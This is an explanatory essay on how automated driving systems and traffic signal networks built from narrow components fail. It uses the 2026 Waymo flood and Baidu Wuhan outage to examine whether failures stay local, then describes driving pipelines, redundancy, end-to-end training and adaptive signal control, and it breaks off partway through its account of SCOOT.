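# How systems built from many narrow AI components fail: automated vehicles and traffic management

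## The claim that failures stay local, and the terms it needs

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a person at the controls, and a robotaxi is a taxi that uses one. Traffic management systems time the signals at junctions, count passing vehicles and warn drivers of trouble ahead. Engineers build both kinds of system from many parts, each with one bounded task, such as finding pedestrians in a camera image, predicting where they will walk, or setting how long a light stays green. Failures in these systems usually cause a crash, a stalled car or a jam rather than a disaster across a city or country. Some people expect failures to stay local in any system made of narrow parts. Whether they are right depends on what "local" means and on several assumptions that people who make the claim seldom state.

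Two robotaxi failures in the spring of 2026 differed widely in scale. On 20 April, an empty car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, drove at reduced speed into a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. The water pulled the car into what WDBO, an Orlando news station, called an "active waterway", and The Washington Times (2026) reported no injuries. On the evening of 31 March, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu had stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and knew of no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026).

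The number of cars involved, one against a hundred, does not fully describe the difference between the two events. Waymo's filing lists 3,791 vehicles with the same defect, so thousands of cars shared the weakness that put one of them in the water in San Antonio. Explaining why that event was nevertheless local requires separate terms for the weakness and its consequences.

### Fault, error and failure

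Engineers have had such terms for decades. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, provides the standard set. It defines a system as a set of components bound together in order to interact. Each component is itself a smaller system, down to whatever level the analyst stops at. "Component" is therefore a relative term. A camera is a component of a car, and the car is a component of a city's traffic, so it helps to fix some levels.

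A component is a part built for one bounded task, with defined inputs and outputs. A composed system is one whose behaviour results from many components passing information to one another. A unit is one vehicle or one junction controller, the smallest thing that can fail on the road by itself. The connections between components carry their own risks. *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (2024), which draws on what practitioners say about their work, traces risk to how an AI component connects with the rest of the machine, including parts from outside suppliers. One participant described the job as dealing with "a lot of components that have to act together as a whole", many of them developed almost entirely separately.

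Three definitions do most of the work:

- A *failure* is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service.
- An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure.
- A *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error. It can lie dormant for years until some input activates it.

Suppose a pedestrian detector was trained on too few pictures of people under umbrellas. This gap in its training is a fault, which stays dormant in dry weather. One wet evening, a woman with an umbrella steps onto a crossing and the detector does not report her. The detector has failed, but for the car as a whole the missing pedestrian is still an internal error. If a laser sensor registers her and the car brakes, a passenger would notice nothing wrong. If no other component detects her, the car drives through the crossing, which is a failure of the unit.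 Avižienis and colleagues treat the failure of any component as a fault in the larger system that contains it, so the same chain then repeats one level up.

In the flood case, all 3,791 vehicles carried the fault, one met the conditions that activated it, and one unit failed.

A *failure mode* is the form a failure takes. The taxonomy sorts failures by whether the output is wrong or mistimed, whether the system signals the problem, whether all users see the same thing, and how bad the consequences are. For a road vehicle, the most important contrast is between halting, where activity stops, and erratic service, where the output continues but makes no sense. A car that halts in its lane calls for very different precautions from one that swerves at random.

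People can also disagree about whether a failure has occurred. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily in *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) thought the Wuhan cars had probably triggered a safety self-check, which would mean they stopped as designed. Under the 2004 definitions, stopping as designed can still count as a failure, because behaviour that matches the specification but leaves the user without acceptable service reveals a fault in the specification.

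### Local, wide and catastrophic

How far a failure spreads is separate from how it happens. In the OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) drew eleven dimensions of harm from more than 30 standards and legal instruments. Four measures based on that list are enough to distinguish the cases that matter in road traffic.

| | People harmed | Area | Duration | Reversibility |
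|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local failure | People in or near one unit; deaths are possible | One vehicle or junction and its surroundings | Until someone fixes or removes the unit | Traffic recovers, though victims may not |
| Wide failure | Many people lose time; usually few suffer injury | Much of a city, or a whole fleet | Hours or days | Traffic and service can return to their earlier state |
| Catastrophic failure | Mass death, or a population without essential functions | Usually a city or more | Months or years, where the damage is to society | Loss of life on a mass scale, or lasting damage to a society's ability to function |

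"Surroundings" is vague, since a stalled car can hold up a street or several kilometres of motorway. In practice, a failure counts as local if removing the one failed unit would stop the harm from growing and let traffic recover. That would have worked in San Antonio, but in Wuhan, towing one car would have left about a hundred others where they were.

"Local" and "wide" describe how far a failure reaches, while the OECD terms grade how bad it is. A fatal crash is grave because death is irreversible, but it is local because the failure stays at the scene and the road reopens. A jam that covers a city for an evening is wide, but most people caught in it will forget it within a week. Under the OECD definitions, a death makes an AI incident serious, while disruption of critical infrastructure is serious only if it is also irreversible. A failure can also be both wide and grave, as when a citywide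 jam keeps an ambulance from reaching a dying patient.

The word "catastrophic" has a narrower meaning in the table than in some of the engineering literature. Avižienis and colleagues apply it to any failure whose harm exceeds the benefit of correct service by orders of magnitude. A taxi ride that causes one death easily meets that definition, but not the one in the table, which covers only mass death and damage to a society. The OECD's term "AI disaster" has a third meaning. It covers events that may test or exceed a community's capacity to cope, and these can be brief and confined to one place.

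The scheme has two weak spots, and one is duration. The Wuhan stoppage kept some passengers in their cars for nearly two hours, according to local media cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), but the service stayed shut for about four months and then returned only in part of the city. The 2004 taxonomy distinguishes an outage, the period of incorrect service after a failure, from a shutdown, an intentional halt by someone with the authority to order it. Waymo's suspension in San Antonio, which lasted weeks, was a shutdown after a local failure. Measured by the outage, Wuhan is an ordinary wide failure. But Baidu had not disclosed the cause or the repairs when FintecDaily wrote in September, so nobody outside can say how much of the four months was caution and how much was a problem that took that long to solve.

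The other weakness of the claim that failures stay local is that it limits the harm from each event but not the total. A fleet that killed one person a week in unconnected crashes would have only local failures, yet no one would call it safe. Perset and Aranda allow for this when they note that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one.

### The argument in six premises

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) contains an early version of the claim. It rates the safety failures of narrow AI as moderate, about as critical as failures of computer security, whereas a single failure of a superintelligent system might allow no recovery. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) makes a related point, counting systems that are capable but narrow and very controllable, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, among the least problematic.

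AlphaGo is an easy example for the claim that failures stay local, because a Go program controls only the stones on a board. But Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's list of past failures includes a warning system that falsely reported a nuclear attack in 1983 and the trading software they blame for the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Both systems had narrow tasks, but their failures could have wide effects. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also expected failures of individual narrow AIs to combine into more complicated ones, though they made that point about general AI. So narrow parts alone don't imply small failures. For road traffic, that conclusion needs six more premises.

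| Premise | What it asserts | Sections that test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Narrow reach | Each component controls little | How an automated driving system is put together; How traffic management is put together, and how it falls back |
| 2. Containment | Most errors are caught before they move the vehicle or change the signal | How an error passes from one component to the next; Floods, closed lanes and hand signals |
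| 3. Safe stop | A unit in trouble can reach a state that does little harm | Stopping as the safe response |
| 4. Independence | Units seldom fail together | Why many vehicles can fail at once |
| 5. Damping | A failed unit's effects fade with distance and time | How a blocked lane becomes a jam, and what limits it |
| 6. Intervention | People can correct the failure before it grows | Remote human helpers and the San Francisco blackout |

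The comparison with air traffic control, power grids, markets and flood barriers tests the six together, as does the section on catastrophic failure.

Whether a component's reach is narrow or wide depends on what its output controls and has little to do with how capable the component is. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) grades the risk of an AI system by its coupling to other components, the complexity of their interactions, the energy of what it controls, and the gap in people's knowledge of the system. It places transport in the middle band for energy. By those criteria, a pedestrian detector inside one car has a narrow reach, and software that chooses routes for a thousand cars has a wide one, even if routing is the simpler task.

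The claim that failures stay local has decent general support. Avižienis and colleagues observe that many errors never show outside the system, either because redundancy (some of it unplanned) masks them or because the affected data is overwritten or never needed. But checks catch only the errors their designers anticipated. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) draws on Normal Accident Theory, a body of work on disasters in complex technology, to separate isolated failures from system failures. In a system failure, the harm can come from the interaction of components when no specific one has failed, in which case a check on each component's output would find nothing wrong.

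The idea of a safe stop depends on the difference between two engineering terms. A fail-halt system fails, to an acceptable extent, only by halting, while a fail-safe system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. On a quiet street, a fail-halt car is nearly fail-safe as well. On the elevated ring road in Wuhan, however, halting was not a minor failure. The Los Angeles Times reported that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had halted in the middle lane with traffic passing on both sides.

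The arithmetic depends most on whether failures are independent. In a fleet of 500 cars, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stalled at any given moment, the chance that 100 or more are stalled at once is below 10⁻¹⁹⁰ if the stalls are independent. If the cars also share a server whose loss stops all of them, and that server is down one moment in ten thousand, the chance rises to about one in ten thousand, and making the individual cars more reliable barely lowers it. Whatever investigators conclude about Wuhan, a hundred cars did not stop by coincidence. The 2004 taxonomy explains where such links come from. Duplicate hardware tends to wear out at different times, but copies of one design share its faults, and a robotaxi fleet typically runs many copies of the same software.

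Damping, which is easy to confuse with independence, fails when one stopped unit disrupts others that were working, as when a queue grows until it blocks the junction behind it. If a single cause disrupts many units directly, it is independence that has failed.

Intervention works when people can correct a failure faster than it grows. Central control of a fleet helps them do this. Waymo applied its interim restrictions to every affected vehicle on the day of the flood, according to its filing with NHTSA. But a channel that can deliver a correction to thousands of cars in a day can deliver a mistake just as fast, so a design that strengthens intervention may weaken independence.

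One false premise may do little harm while the others hold. Narrow reach, containment and safe stop reduce how often units fail and how much harm each failure does. A failure becomes wide only if many units fail together or the effects of a few spread, and in either case only if people are too slow to stop it. The premises therefore support the conclusion that most failures of such systems will be local, but they do not guarantee that all will be, because several premises can fail at the same time.

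*Disrupting the Coming Robot Stampedes* (2018) describes an imagined wildfire in Southern California. Police close a highway, and the routing software in thousands of automated cars finds the best remaining way out, a two-lane ridge road that leads into the fire. Containment fails because the cars were never trained on sheets of flame, and none makes a safe stop. Independence fails because all the guidance systems choose the same route. Damping fails because the road still looks open to the cars behind. The police closure, a sensible human intervention, sends the traffic that way, and with three to four cars leaving the road every second, a thousand would be lost in about five minutes. The story is invented and gives no reason to think such an event is likely, but its cars handle many circumstances flawlessly, and the routing software does exactly what it was designed to do.

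## How an automated driving system is put together

A single driving decision is enough to test the premise of narrow reach, which holds that each component controls little. A car is travelling at 40 km/h along a street where a delivery van is stopped at the kerb. A cyclist rides out from behind the van, 20 metres ahead of the car. The car covers 11 metres every second, and hard braking on a dry road takes a little under 9 metres. That leaves about one second for everything that must happen from when the cyclist comes into view to when the brakes reach full pressure.

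In the classic design, a chain of components shares that second. Much of what outsiders know about such chains comes from Autoware, an open-source driving system, and Apollo, Baidu's driving platform, which has an open version. Companies publish few timings for their commercial cars, so the rates below are typical of open designs. *Enabling Level-4 Autonomous Driving on a Single $1k Off-the-Shelf Card* (2021) describes a pipeline derived from Autoware that runs prediction and planning 10 times a second and sends commands to the vehicle 100 times a second. The driverless car in *Dataflow Accelerator Architecture for Autonomous Machine Computing* (2021) also runs 10 cycles a second, and its camera detection runs several times faster.

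| Component | What goes in | What comes out | Runs per second | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Light, laser echoes, radio echoes | Images, 3D points, speeds | 10 or more | Glare, spray, objects out of sight |
| Localization | 3D points and a stored map | The car's position and heading | Up to 10 | A position that is slightly off, or late |
| Detection and tracking | Images and 3D points | A list of objects with type, place and velocity | About 8 to 10, more for cameras | An object missed, mislabelled or flickering |
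| Prediction | The object list and the map | Likely paths of each object | 10 | The right object with the wrong intention |
| Planning | Predictions, position and route | A path and speed for the next few seconds | 10 | A path that is too timid or too bold |
| Control | The planned path | Steering, motor and brake commands | Up to 100 | Accurate pursuit of an outdated path |

### From sensor to brake

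None of the car's sensors can detect the cyclist while the van hides her. When her front wheel emerges, lidar, which times the echoes of laser pulses, returns a handful of points at an exact distance. A camera captures a sliver of tyre and, a moment later, an outstretched arm. Radar measures speed directly and works through fog and heavy rain that would obscure a camera's view. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that these differences mean a driverless car needs all three. Tesla disagrees and relies on cameras alone. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) contrasts the two approaches in the companies' robotaxis in Austin, Texas.

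Localization runs at the same time, matching the laser points against a stored map to find the car's position. The map then supplies details the sensors cannot yet detect, such as a cycle lane that continues behind the van. If the position is off by half a metre, the system could place the cyclist on the wrong side of a lane line. Late position fixes also cause problems. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measured an average of 7.5 fixes a second over ten-minute runs on a driverless vehicle running Autoware, although the localization module could deliver up to 10. Changing only the way data reached the module raised the rate to 9.5.

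Detection puts a labelled box around the cyclist in each frame, and tracking links the boxes across frames to work out her speed and direction. *ADPerf* (2025) tested Autoware in random simulated traffic and found that the whole detection pipeline took 128.1 milliseconds on average, which was too slow to keep up with the lidar, and 6.8% of lidar frames went unused. Delays can also occur after detection. In Apollo, according to *COLA* (2023), prediction and planning do not process an object during the first frames in which it appears. Such a delay can keep the car from braking repeatedly for false detections that last only one frame.

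The prediction component then estimates where the cyclist may go over the next few seconds. It relies on her past movement, but the system has only two or three frames of her, which is too few to show whether she means to turn along the kerb or cross the whole road.

The planner chooses a path and a speed that keep clear of her likely positions. Apollo's planner, as *SafePlanner* (2026) describes it, picks one of 14 "scenes" in every cycle, such as following a lane or making an emergency stop. Each scene consists of stages, such as creeping or stopping, and each stage runs a series of small computations that produce the points of the path. Engineers can read a rule-based planner like this line by line, and *MAP* (2025) calls such systems interpretable and safe but adds that they struggle in complex situations. A rule for braking for a cyclist on an empty street is simple to write, but it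 is harder to write one that also handles a lorry close behind and a gap opening on the left.

Control turns the path into steering angles and brake pressure. In the Autoware-derived pipeline, it must issue a command every 10 milliseconds whether or not a new plan has arrived. If detection takes too long, the controller keeps following an old path, even if a cyclist has since entered the street. *VAP* (2024) rates control as the lightest module and the most vulnerable to errors, probably because no later module can correct its mistakes. But a good controller can make up for slow perception. In closed-loop tests, where each command changes what the car meets next, *Beyond Planning* (2026) held a network's last command constant until the next perception result came in. Driving scores collapsed at five results a second but stayed steady when a fast control path kept adjusting the command between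 results.

Detection takes 0.13 seconds and waiting for two more frames takes 0.2. If prediction and planning take 0.1 seconds each and the brakes take 0.15 to build pressure, the total is roughly 0.7 of the one second available, and the car stops about 3.5 metres short of the cyclist. *COLA* also found that heavy traffic can slow prediction by a factor of 1.5 and planning by 1.8, which would reduce that margin by nearly 1.5 metres.

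The premise of narrow reach holds inside the vehicle, because all of these components feed into the steering, motor and brakes of one car. A mistake in any of them can kill the cyclist, but none of their outputs can stop a car in the next street.

### The operational design domain

The pipeline only has to work on the roads and in the weather, hours and speeds its engineers designed it for, which together are called its operational design domain. A domain might cover the mapped streets of one city, day and night, in any weather except snow. Robotaxis are Level 4 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International, which means the system drives and handles its own failures without human help, but only inside its domain. In October 2025, Tesla's domain for driverless rides in Austin was limited to speeds of up to 40 mph, according to its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into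 Tesla's Autonomous Future*.

A system's stated domain can include conditions that are rare in its training data. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 8,000 hours of driving data by the same kinds of condition. About 52% came from urban roads and 4% from rural ones, while 70% came from dry surfaces and 5% from snow or ice. A network trained on that mixture gets about fourteen times as much training on dry surfaces as on snow or ice.

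Geographic limits are easy to enforce, because an operator can draw a boundary on the map and the planner accepts no route across it. Weather is harder, because the car has to use the same sensors that the weather is degrading to recognise that it is leaving its domain. Waymo's restrictions after the San Antonio flood in effect redrew the domain, and they had to come from outside the car.

### What lies outside the car

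None of the outside services takes part in braking for the cyclist, because the time for a round trip over a mobile network is too unpredictable for a one-second limit. Even Tesla's very large neural network runs in the car, not in a data centre (Elluswamy, 2026, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*). The outside services work over minutes, days or weeks. Their details differ between companies, but a robotaxi fleet typically has five such services.

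| Service | What it gives the car | Which cars share it |
|---|---|---|
| Map updates | Changes to lanes, signs and signals | Every car in the mapped city |
| Weather and road-closure feeds | Streets or districts to avoid | Every car in the affected area |
| Fleet dispatch | The next trip, and where to wait | Every car in the service |
| Over-the-air software | A new version of the driving software | Every car on that version, often the whole fleet |
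| Remote assistance | An answer to a question, or a suggested path | All cars share the staff and the link, but each answer usually concerns one car |

A car can check some of these services against its own sensors, but not others. Waymo treats its map as another input alongside the sensors and updates it continuously, so the onboard computer can focus on changes, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. If the map is out of date, the cameras may still detect the sign. But no sensor can detect that dispatch has sent forty cars to the same street, because each car receives an order that looks sensible by itself.

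Software is the most completely shared of the five. Tesla ships its self-driving software to 1.3 million vehicles, according to Elluswamy. Most of them have a driver who is supposed to be watching, but a defect in a new version would still reach every vehicle that installs it. So the premise of narrow reach holds for the pipeline but not for what surrounds it.

### Redundancy in the vehicle

If the power steering or brake booster fails in a conventional car, the driver can still steer and brake using muscle power. A car with no driver needs a second way to do both, such as a backup steering motor and a backup brake actuator with their own power and control lines, so that it can still stop under control if one part breaks. Baidu Apollo's *Apollo Automotive Robot* lists ten kinds of redundancy in the company's sixth-generation robotaxi, including steering, braking, power, perception, computing,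 localization and the 5G link.

According to Elluswamy, each Tesla has two computer chips with redundant sensor inputs and power supplies. Each chip runs a copy of the neural networks, the two cross-check each other, and either can drive the car alone. When both are working, the car uses them together to drive better, so if one fails, the car continues with less computing power than usual. This setup protects well against a burnt-out chip but much less against a gap in training, because both copies would probably miss the cyclist's half-hidden wheel and the cross-check would find no disagreement.

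*AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, a report from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, includes an entry on Baidu's robotaxis. The entry claims that the ten layers and a companion safety system bring the probability of system failure below 10⁻⁸, close to the reliability of an airliner. It gives no unit, so the figure could be per hour, per trip or per kilometre. A probability this low also depends heavily on redundant parts failing independently. Suppose each of two computers fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. If just one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both, the rate rises a hundredfold, to about one in a million hours.

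A separate collision checker guards against bad decisions instead of broken parts. In Waymo's cars, an AI-based validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. If the planner tried to squeeze past the cyclist, the layer should block the attempt, but it can do so only if the cyclist appears in its inputs. The layer may also be only partly independent of the planner. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the model that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them, and that the model's lists of objects help make validation possible. If the checker relied on those lists alone, it would miss any cyclist they left out. A checker with its own detector would catch more of these cases, but it would probably also make the car brake more often for objects that aren't there.

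### From separate modules to end-to-end training

Engineers used to build each stage of the pipeline to its own target. They scored the detector on how many objects it found and the predictor on how closely its paths matched real ones, and then connected the two. End-to-end training adjusts the whole pipeline at once, based on how good the final driving is.

Tesla made the change most publicly. According to the trade news site Teslarati, its older design used neural networks to build a three-dimensional picture from camera images, and conventional path algorithms then chose the steering and braking. Teslarati reported that V12, the version that replaced those algorithms, went to Tesla employees in November 2023. Elluswamy now describes a single network that receives some 30 seconds of video from seven or eight cameras, along with the route and the car's own motion. He estimates that this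 input is about two billion tokens, or units of data, which the network reduces to two, one for the next steering command and one for the next acceleration.

Waymo also trains its system end to end but keeps visible divisions between components. A "sensor fusion encoder" combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns for itself. A slower vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, runs alongside the encoder for scenes that need interpretation, such as a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes look clear. A "world decoder" uses both outputs to produce predictions, map elements and trajectories. For speed, the cars run smaller "student" models that Waymo trains to imitate larger ones.

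The fast encoder is meant for cases like the cyclist. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov gave almost the same example, an object appearing from behind a parked car, and said that "milliseconds really matter." Even so, Waymo has given up the older design of separate modules for pedestrians, cars and green lights, which it calls "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale.

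Baidu has disclosed less. It says its ADFM driving model learns natural trajectories from human driving data, and it uses a vision-language model to interpret street scenes. When the company added ADFM to its open platform in late 2024, perception, localization, and planning and control remained separate modules, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The cars Baidu runs commercially may differ from the open platform.

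### Whether "many narrow components" still fits

The first argument for removing handovers between modules is that they discard information. Suppose the visible sliver of wheel gives a detector 40% confidence that a cyclist is there, and the detector reports only objects above 50%. The planner then receives the same list as it would for an empty street. In a single network, the weak evidence can still affect the output, and the car can slow down before the cyclist's presence is certain. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about modular designs in general. They argue that each module is optimized for a target only loosely related to good driving, and that the planner works from delayed or simplified versions of the sensor data.

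Tesla's favourite example is a large puddle on a two-way road. A driver who can see that the oncoming lane is empty steers around the water, but Elluswamy argues that it is close to impossible to write a rule that weighs driving through a puddle against entering the oncoming lane. He also showed a highway clip in which the car ahead began to spin, and the Tesla started braking before that car hit the barrier and bounced back into its lane. Tesla chose these clips, and they don't show how often the same network gets such cases wrong.

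Passing data between modules also takes time. For the Autoware vehicle whose position fixes came late, the researchers estimated that faster communication between modules would cut the total delay by an average of about 232 milliseconds, during which the approaching car travels two and a half metres. Elluswamy adds that a single network takes the same time for every decision, whereas the delay of a branching pipeline varies.

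A predictable delay helps only if it is short, and large models are often slow. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested driving models on an actual vehicle with a deadline of 1.2 seconds from camera frame to finished plan. One model, DriveVA, took a median of 1.5 seconds and missed the deadline on every plan. With that delay, the car on the cyclist's street would still be travelling at more than 30 km/h when it reached her. Tesla's production network is presumably much faster than a research model on a test platform. Waymo found vision-language models too slow for real-time control, so it runs one beside a faster encoder.

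Without separate modules, engineers lose the chance to inspect each stage. If a modular car hits the cyclist, they can check whether she was on the object list and, if she was, check her predicted path to find the stage that went wrong. They can also test the detector alone on a million pictures of bicycles before any car uses it. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car has no "refresh" button when they do. Waymo sells the alternative, but Elluswamy concedes part of the point, saying Tesla once preferred modules because they were "so much easier to debug".

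Tesla's remedy is to have the same network produce extra outputs, such as detected vehicles, road boundaries or an explanation in plain language, which engineers can use to trace a mistake. The planner in a modular car works only from the object list, but Tesla's steering can depend on features that never appear in the extra outputs, so a display could show the cyclist correctly while the car drove on. Elluswamy calls everything except the control actions "auxiliary", though he adds that the extra outputs can help the network arrive at the right action. The robotaxi developer Motional and researchers at MIT are working on the same problem with a method that translates a driving network's internal state into concepts people recognise.

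Crash statistics can't settle the dispute yet. Waymo (2026) reports that its vehicles had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over more than 220 million driverless miles. Elluswamy claims that, over 10 billion miles, driving with Tesla's system was twice as safe as driving a Tesla manually, but a person supervised the system for most of those miles. The two fleets also use different sensors and drive on different roads, and the companies count different kinds of crash, so neither figure isolates the effect of the architecture.

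Modular and end-to-end designs overlap in practice. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov said in an interview quoted by Understanding AI that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained rather than how it is structured, and a company can train separate modules this way. Guan and colleagues found that many current end-to-end systems retain object representations, route encodings and safety filters. The research model in *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) generates candidate paths in one part and scores them for safety and efficiency in another. The open-source *AutoE2E* (2026) still takes a detailed map and a route as inputs, and its developers say they have not yet validated it in closed-loop driving.

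"Many narrow components" therefore remains a fair description of the whole car, with its sensors, duplicate computers, brake and steering actuators and, at Waymo, a separate checker. It describes the driving software less and less well, since Waymo's has a few large parts and Tesla's is close to a single one. That single part has a very broad task, handling everything from puddles to cyclists, but its reach is as narrow as a brake controller's because it outputs only two numbers, which move one car. End-to-end training therefore barely affects the premise of narrow reach, but it makes errors harder to contain because there are fewer points between camera and wheel where anything could intercept them.

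It also affects how engineers test a repair. If they improve a separate cyclist detector, they can retest the detector first and then the car. Retraining a single network to handle cyclists better may alter how it treats puddles, so they have to retest everything. Elluswamy responds that a network with enough capacity can learn all the cases together, without one fix breaking another, and that Tesla checks this by replaying old failures in simulation before each release. If a case is missing from those simulations, the new behaviour is first tested on the road, in every car that has installed the update.

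## How traffic management is put together, and how it falls back

Traffic signals also consist of narrow parts, but engineers arranged them in layers that can keep working without the layers above. A junction that loses contact with the city's computer goes on changing its lights, and one whose own computer breaks can still flash red. This protects single junctions well but a whole city less well, because the higher layers control many junctions at once, which weakens the assumption that a narrow component affects only a small area.

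### From the road surface to the control room

The lowest layer is the vehicle detector. This is usually an inductive loop, a coil of wire in the road that registers the metal of a passing car. In *A Review of SCATS Operation and Deployment in Dublin*, McCann describes loops about 4.5 metres long, set just behind the stop line. Many of Dublin's junctions also use video, radar or thermal cameras.

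The detectors feed a controller, a small computer in a roadside cabinet that switches the lights at one junction. It works through phases, each giving a green light to traffic movements that can safely run together. It can end a green early when traffic is light and skip a phase when no one is waiting for it. It also enforces safety timings, such as the interval between one street's green and the next street's. In Dublin a central computer normally sets all the other timings, but the controller keeps control of the safety timings. A bad command from the central computer can therefore give a street too little green, but it can't remove the interval that lets the junction clear.

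Signal cabinets in the United States also contain a conflict monitor, a separate device that checks which lights are on. If two conflicting movements get green together, the monitor overrides the controller and makes every signal at the junction flash, according to MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide to a regional signal programme. *Chapter 4G. Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals*, in the US national manual on signs and signals, requires an independent flasher at every signal. The flashing must continue even if someone switches off or removes the controller, the monitor or both.

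A conflict monitor's task is much easier than that of a robotaxi's collision checker. The monitor needs a list of greens that must never appear together, which an engineer can write in full for any junction, as nobody can for the trajectories a car must never follow. The monitor is also simpler than the controller and a different device, so the two are unlikely to share a software fault.

But the monitor checks only the signal's electrical state. Jefferson County, Colorado, explains in *Is it possible for two conflicting directions of traffic* that accidents and strong winds occasionally rotate a signal head until the wrong street can see it. The monitor then detects no conflict because the correct lights are on, but drivers on two crossing streets may both see green.

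The next layer coordinates junctions along a corridor using three numbers. The cycle time is how long a junction takes to run through all its phases, the split is each phase's share of that time, and the offset is the delay between the start of green at one junction and at the next. At 50 km/h, a group of cars covers 400 metres in about 29 seconds, so an offset of 29 seconds between junctions that far apart lets them arrive on green. Coordinated junctions need a common cycle time, though some can run at exactly half of it, because otherwise the offset would drift with every cycle.

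The city control centre is the level above the corridors. In Dublin, each regional computer can coordinate up to 250 junctions. A central computer links the regional computers, so operators can reach more than 750 junctions through one system.

National motorway control covers the largest area. England's smart motorways use electronic signs to vary the speed limit and close lanes, and some have no hard shoulder, the strip where broken-down cars can stop. National Highways' *BBC Panorama on smart motorway technology*, the operator's reply to a critical television programme, describes two automated systems. One, MIDAS, detects queues and sets warnings and speed limits. The other uses radar to find stopped vehicles. Highways England's *Stopped vehicle detection upgrades*, an older description from the same organisation, says this typically happens within 20 seconds. A car travelling at 70 mph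 covers more than 600 metres in that time, so the radar cannot help a driver who is closer than that when the vehicle ahead stops. Motorway control can also include ramp meters, signals on slip roads that limit the rate at which cars join.

| Layer | What it controls | Reach | Fixed rules or machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle detectors | Nothing directly; they report traffic | A lane or an approach | Fixed rules for loops; often trained networks for video |
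| Junction controller | The order and length of phases | One junction | Fixed rules |
| Conflict monitor | The switch to flashing | One junction | Fixed rules |
| Corridor coordination | Cycle times, splits and offsets | A few junctions to a district | Stored plans or optimisation; learning in some newer systems |
| City control centre | Choice of plans, priorities, fault reports | Hundreds of junctions | Mostly software rules and staff; learning in some newer systems |
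| Motorway control | Speed limits, lane closures, joining traffic | A stretch of road to most of a country | Mostly thresholds and staff |

Machine learning is most common in the cameras that count vehicles and the software that proposes signal timings. The controller and the conflict monitor, which keep crossing streams of traffic apart, use fixed rules. A mistake by a learned component can therefore cause a long queue, but it should not be able to give conflicting streams a green light at the same time.

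### How adaptive control sets a green

The simplest way to coordinate signals is a fixed-time plan, a timetable of green lights that engineers calculate in advance for typical conditions, such as the morning peak. Adaptive control adjusts the timings to current traffic. Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory began work on one such system, SCOOT, in 1973, and Hunt, Robertson and colleagues (1981) describe how it works in *SCOOT*.

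SCOOT's loops are at the upstream end of each street, where cars enter it. The central computer estimates how many cars are queuing, using the stored usual travel time from the loop to the stop line and the current state of the light. The estimate goes wrong if cars park or turn off on the way, so the software checks for signs of error, such as a loop that stays occupied before the predicted queue should have reached it.

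A few seconds before each change of phase, SCOOT compares the effects of changing early, on schedule or late. The shift is 1 to 4 seconds, according to the Traffic Advisory Leaflet's *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999), a UK government publication. The software chooses whichever option gives the lowest degree of saturation on the junction's most heavily loaded approach. Degree of saturation is the arriving traffic as a share of what the green can serve:

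x = qC / sg

Here q is the arriving flow, C the cycle time, g the green time, and s the rate at which a queue moves off on green. Suppose 760 cars an hour arrive on one lane of a main road and 400 on a side street. Each street gets 40 seconds of green in a 90-second cycle, and queues move off at 1,800 cars an hour. The main road is then 95% saturated and the side street 50%. Moving 4 seconds of green from the side street to the main road changes these figures to 86% and 56%. The main road is still more heavily loaded, so later decisions would probably give it more green.

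SCOOT adjusts offsets and cycle times less often. Once per cycle, it can shift a junction's offset by 4 seconds either way. Every five minutes, or every two and a half if cycle times are rising rapidly, it can change the cycle time of a whole group of junctions by 4, 8 or 16 seconds. It aims to keep the busiest junction at about 90% saturation. Longer cycles carry more traffic because each phase change wastes a few seconds, and longer cycles have fewer changes per hour. If phase changes waste 10 seconds per cycle, a 40-second cycle leaves 75% of the time for moving traffic and a 120-second cycle leaves 92%.

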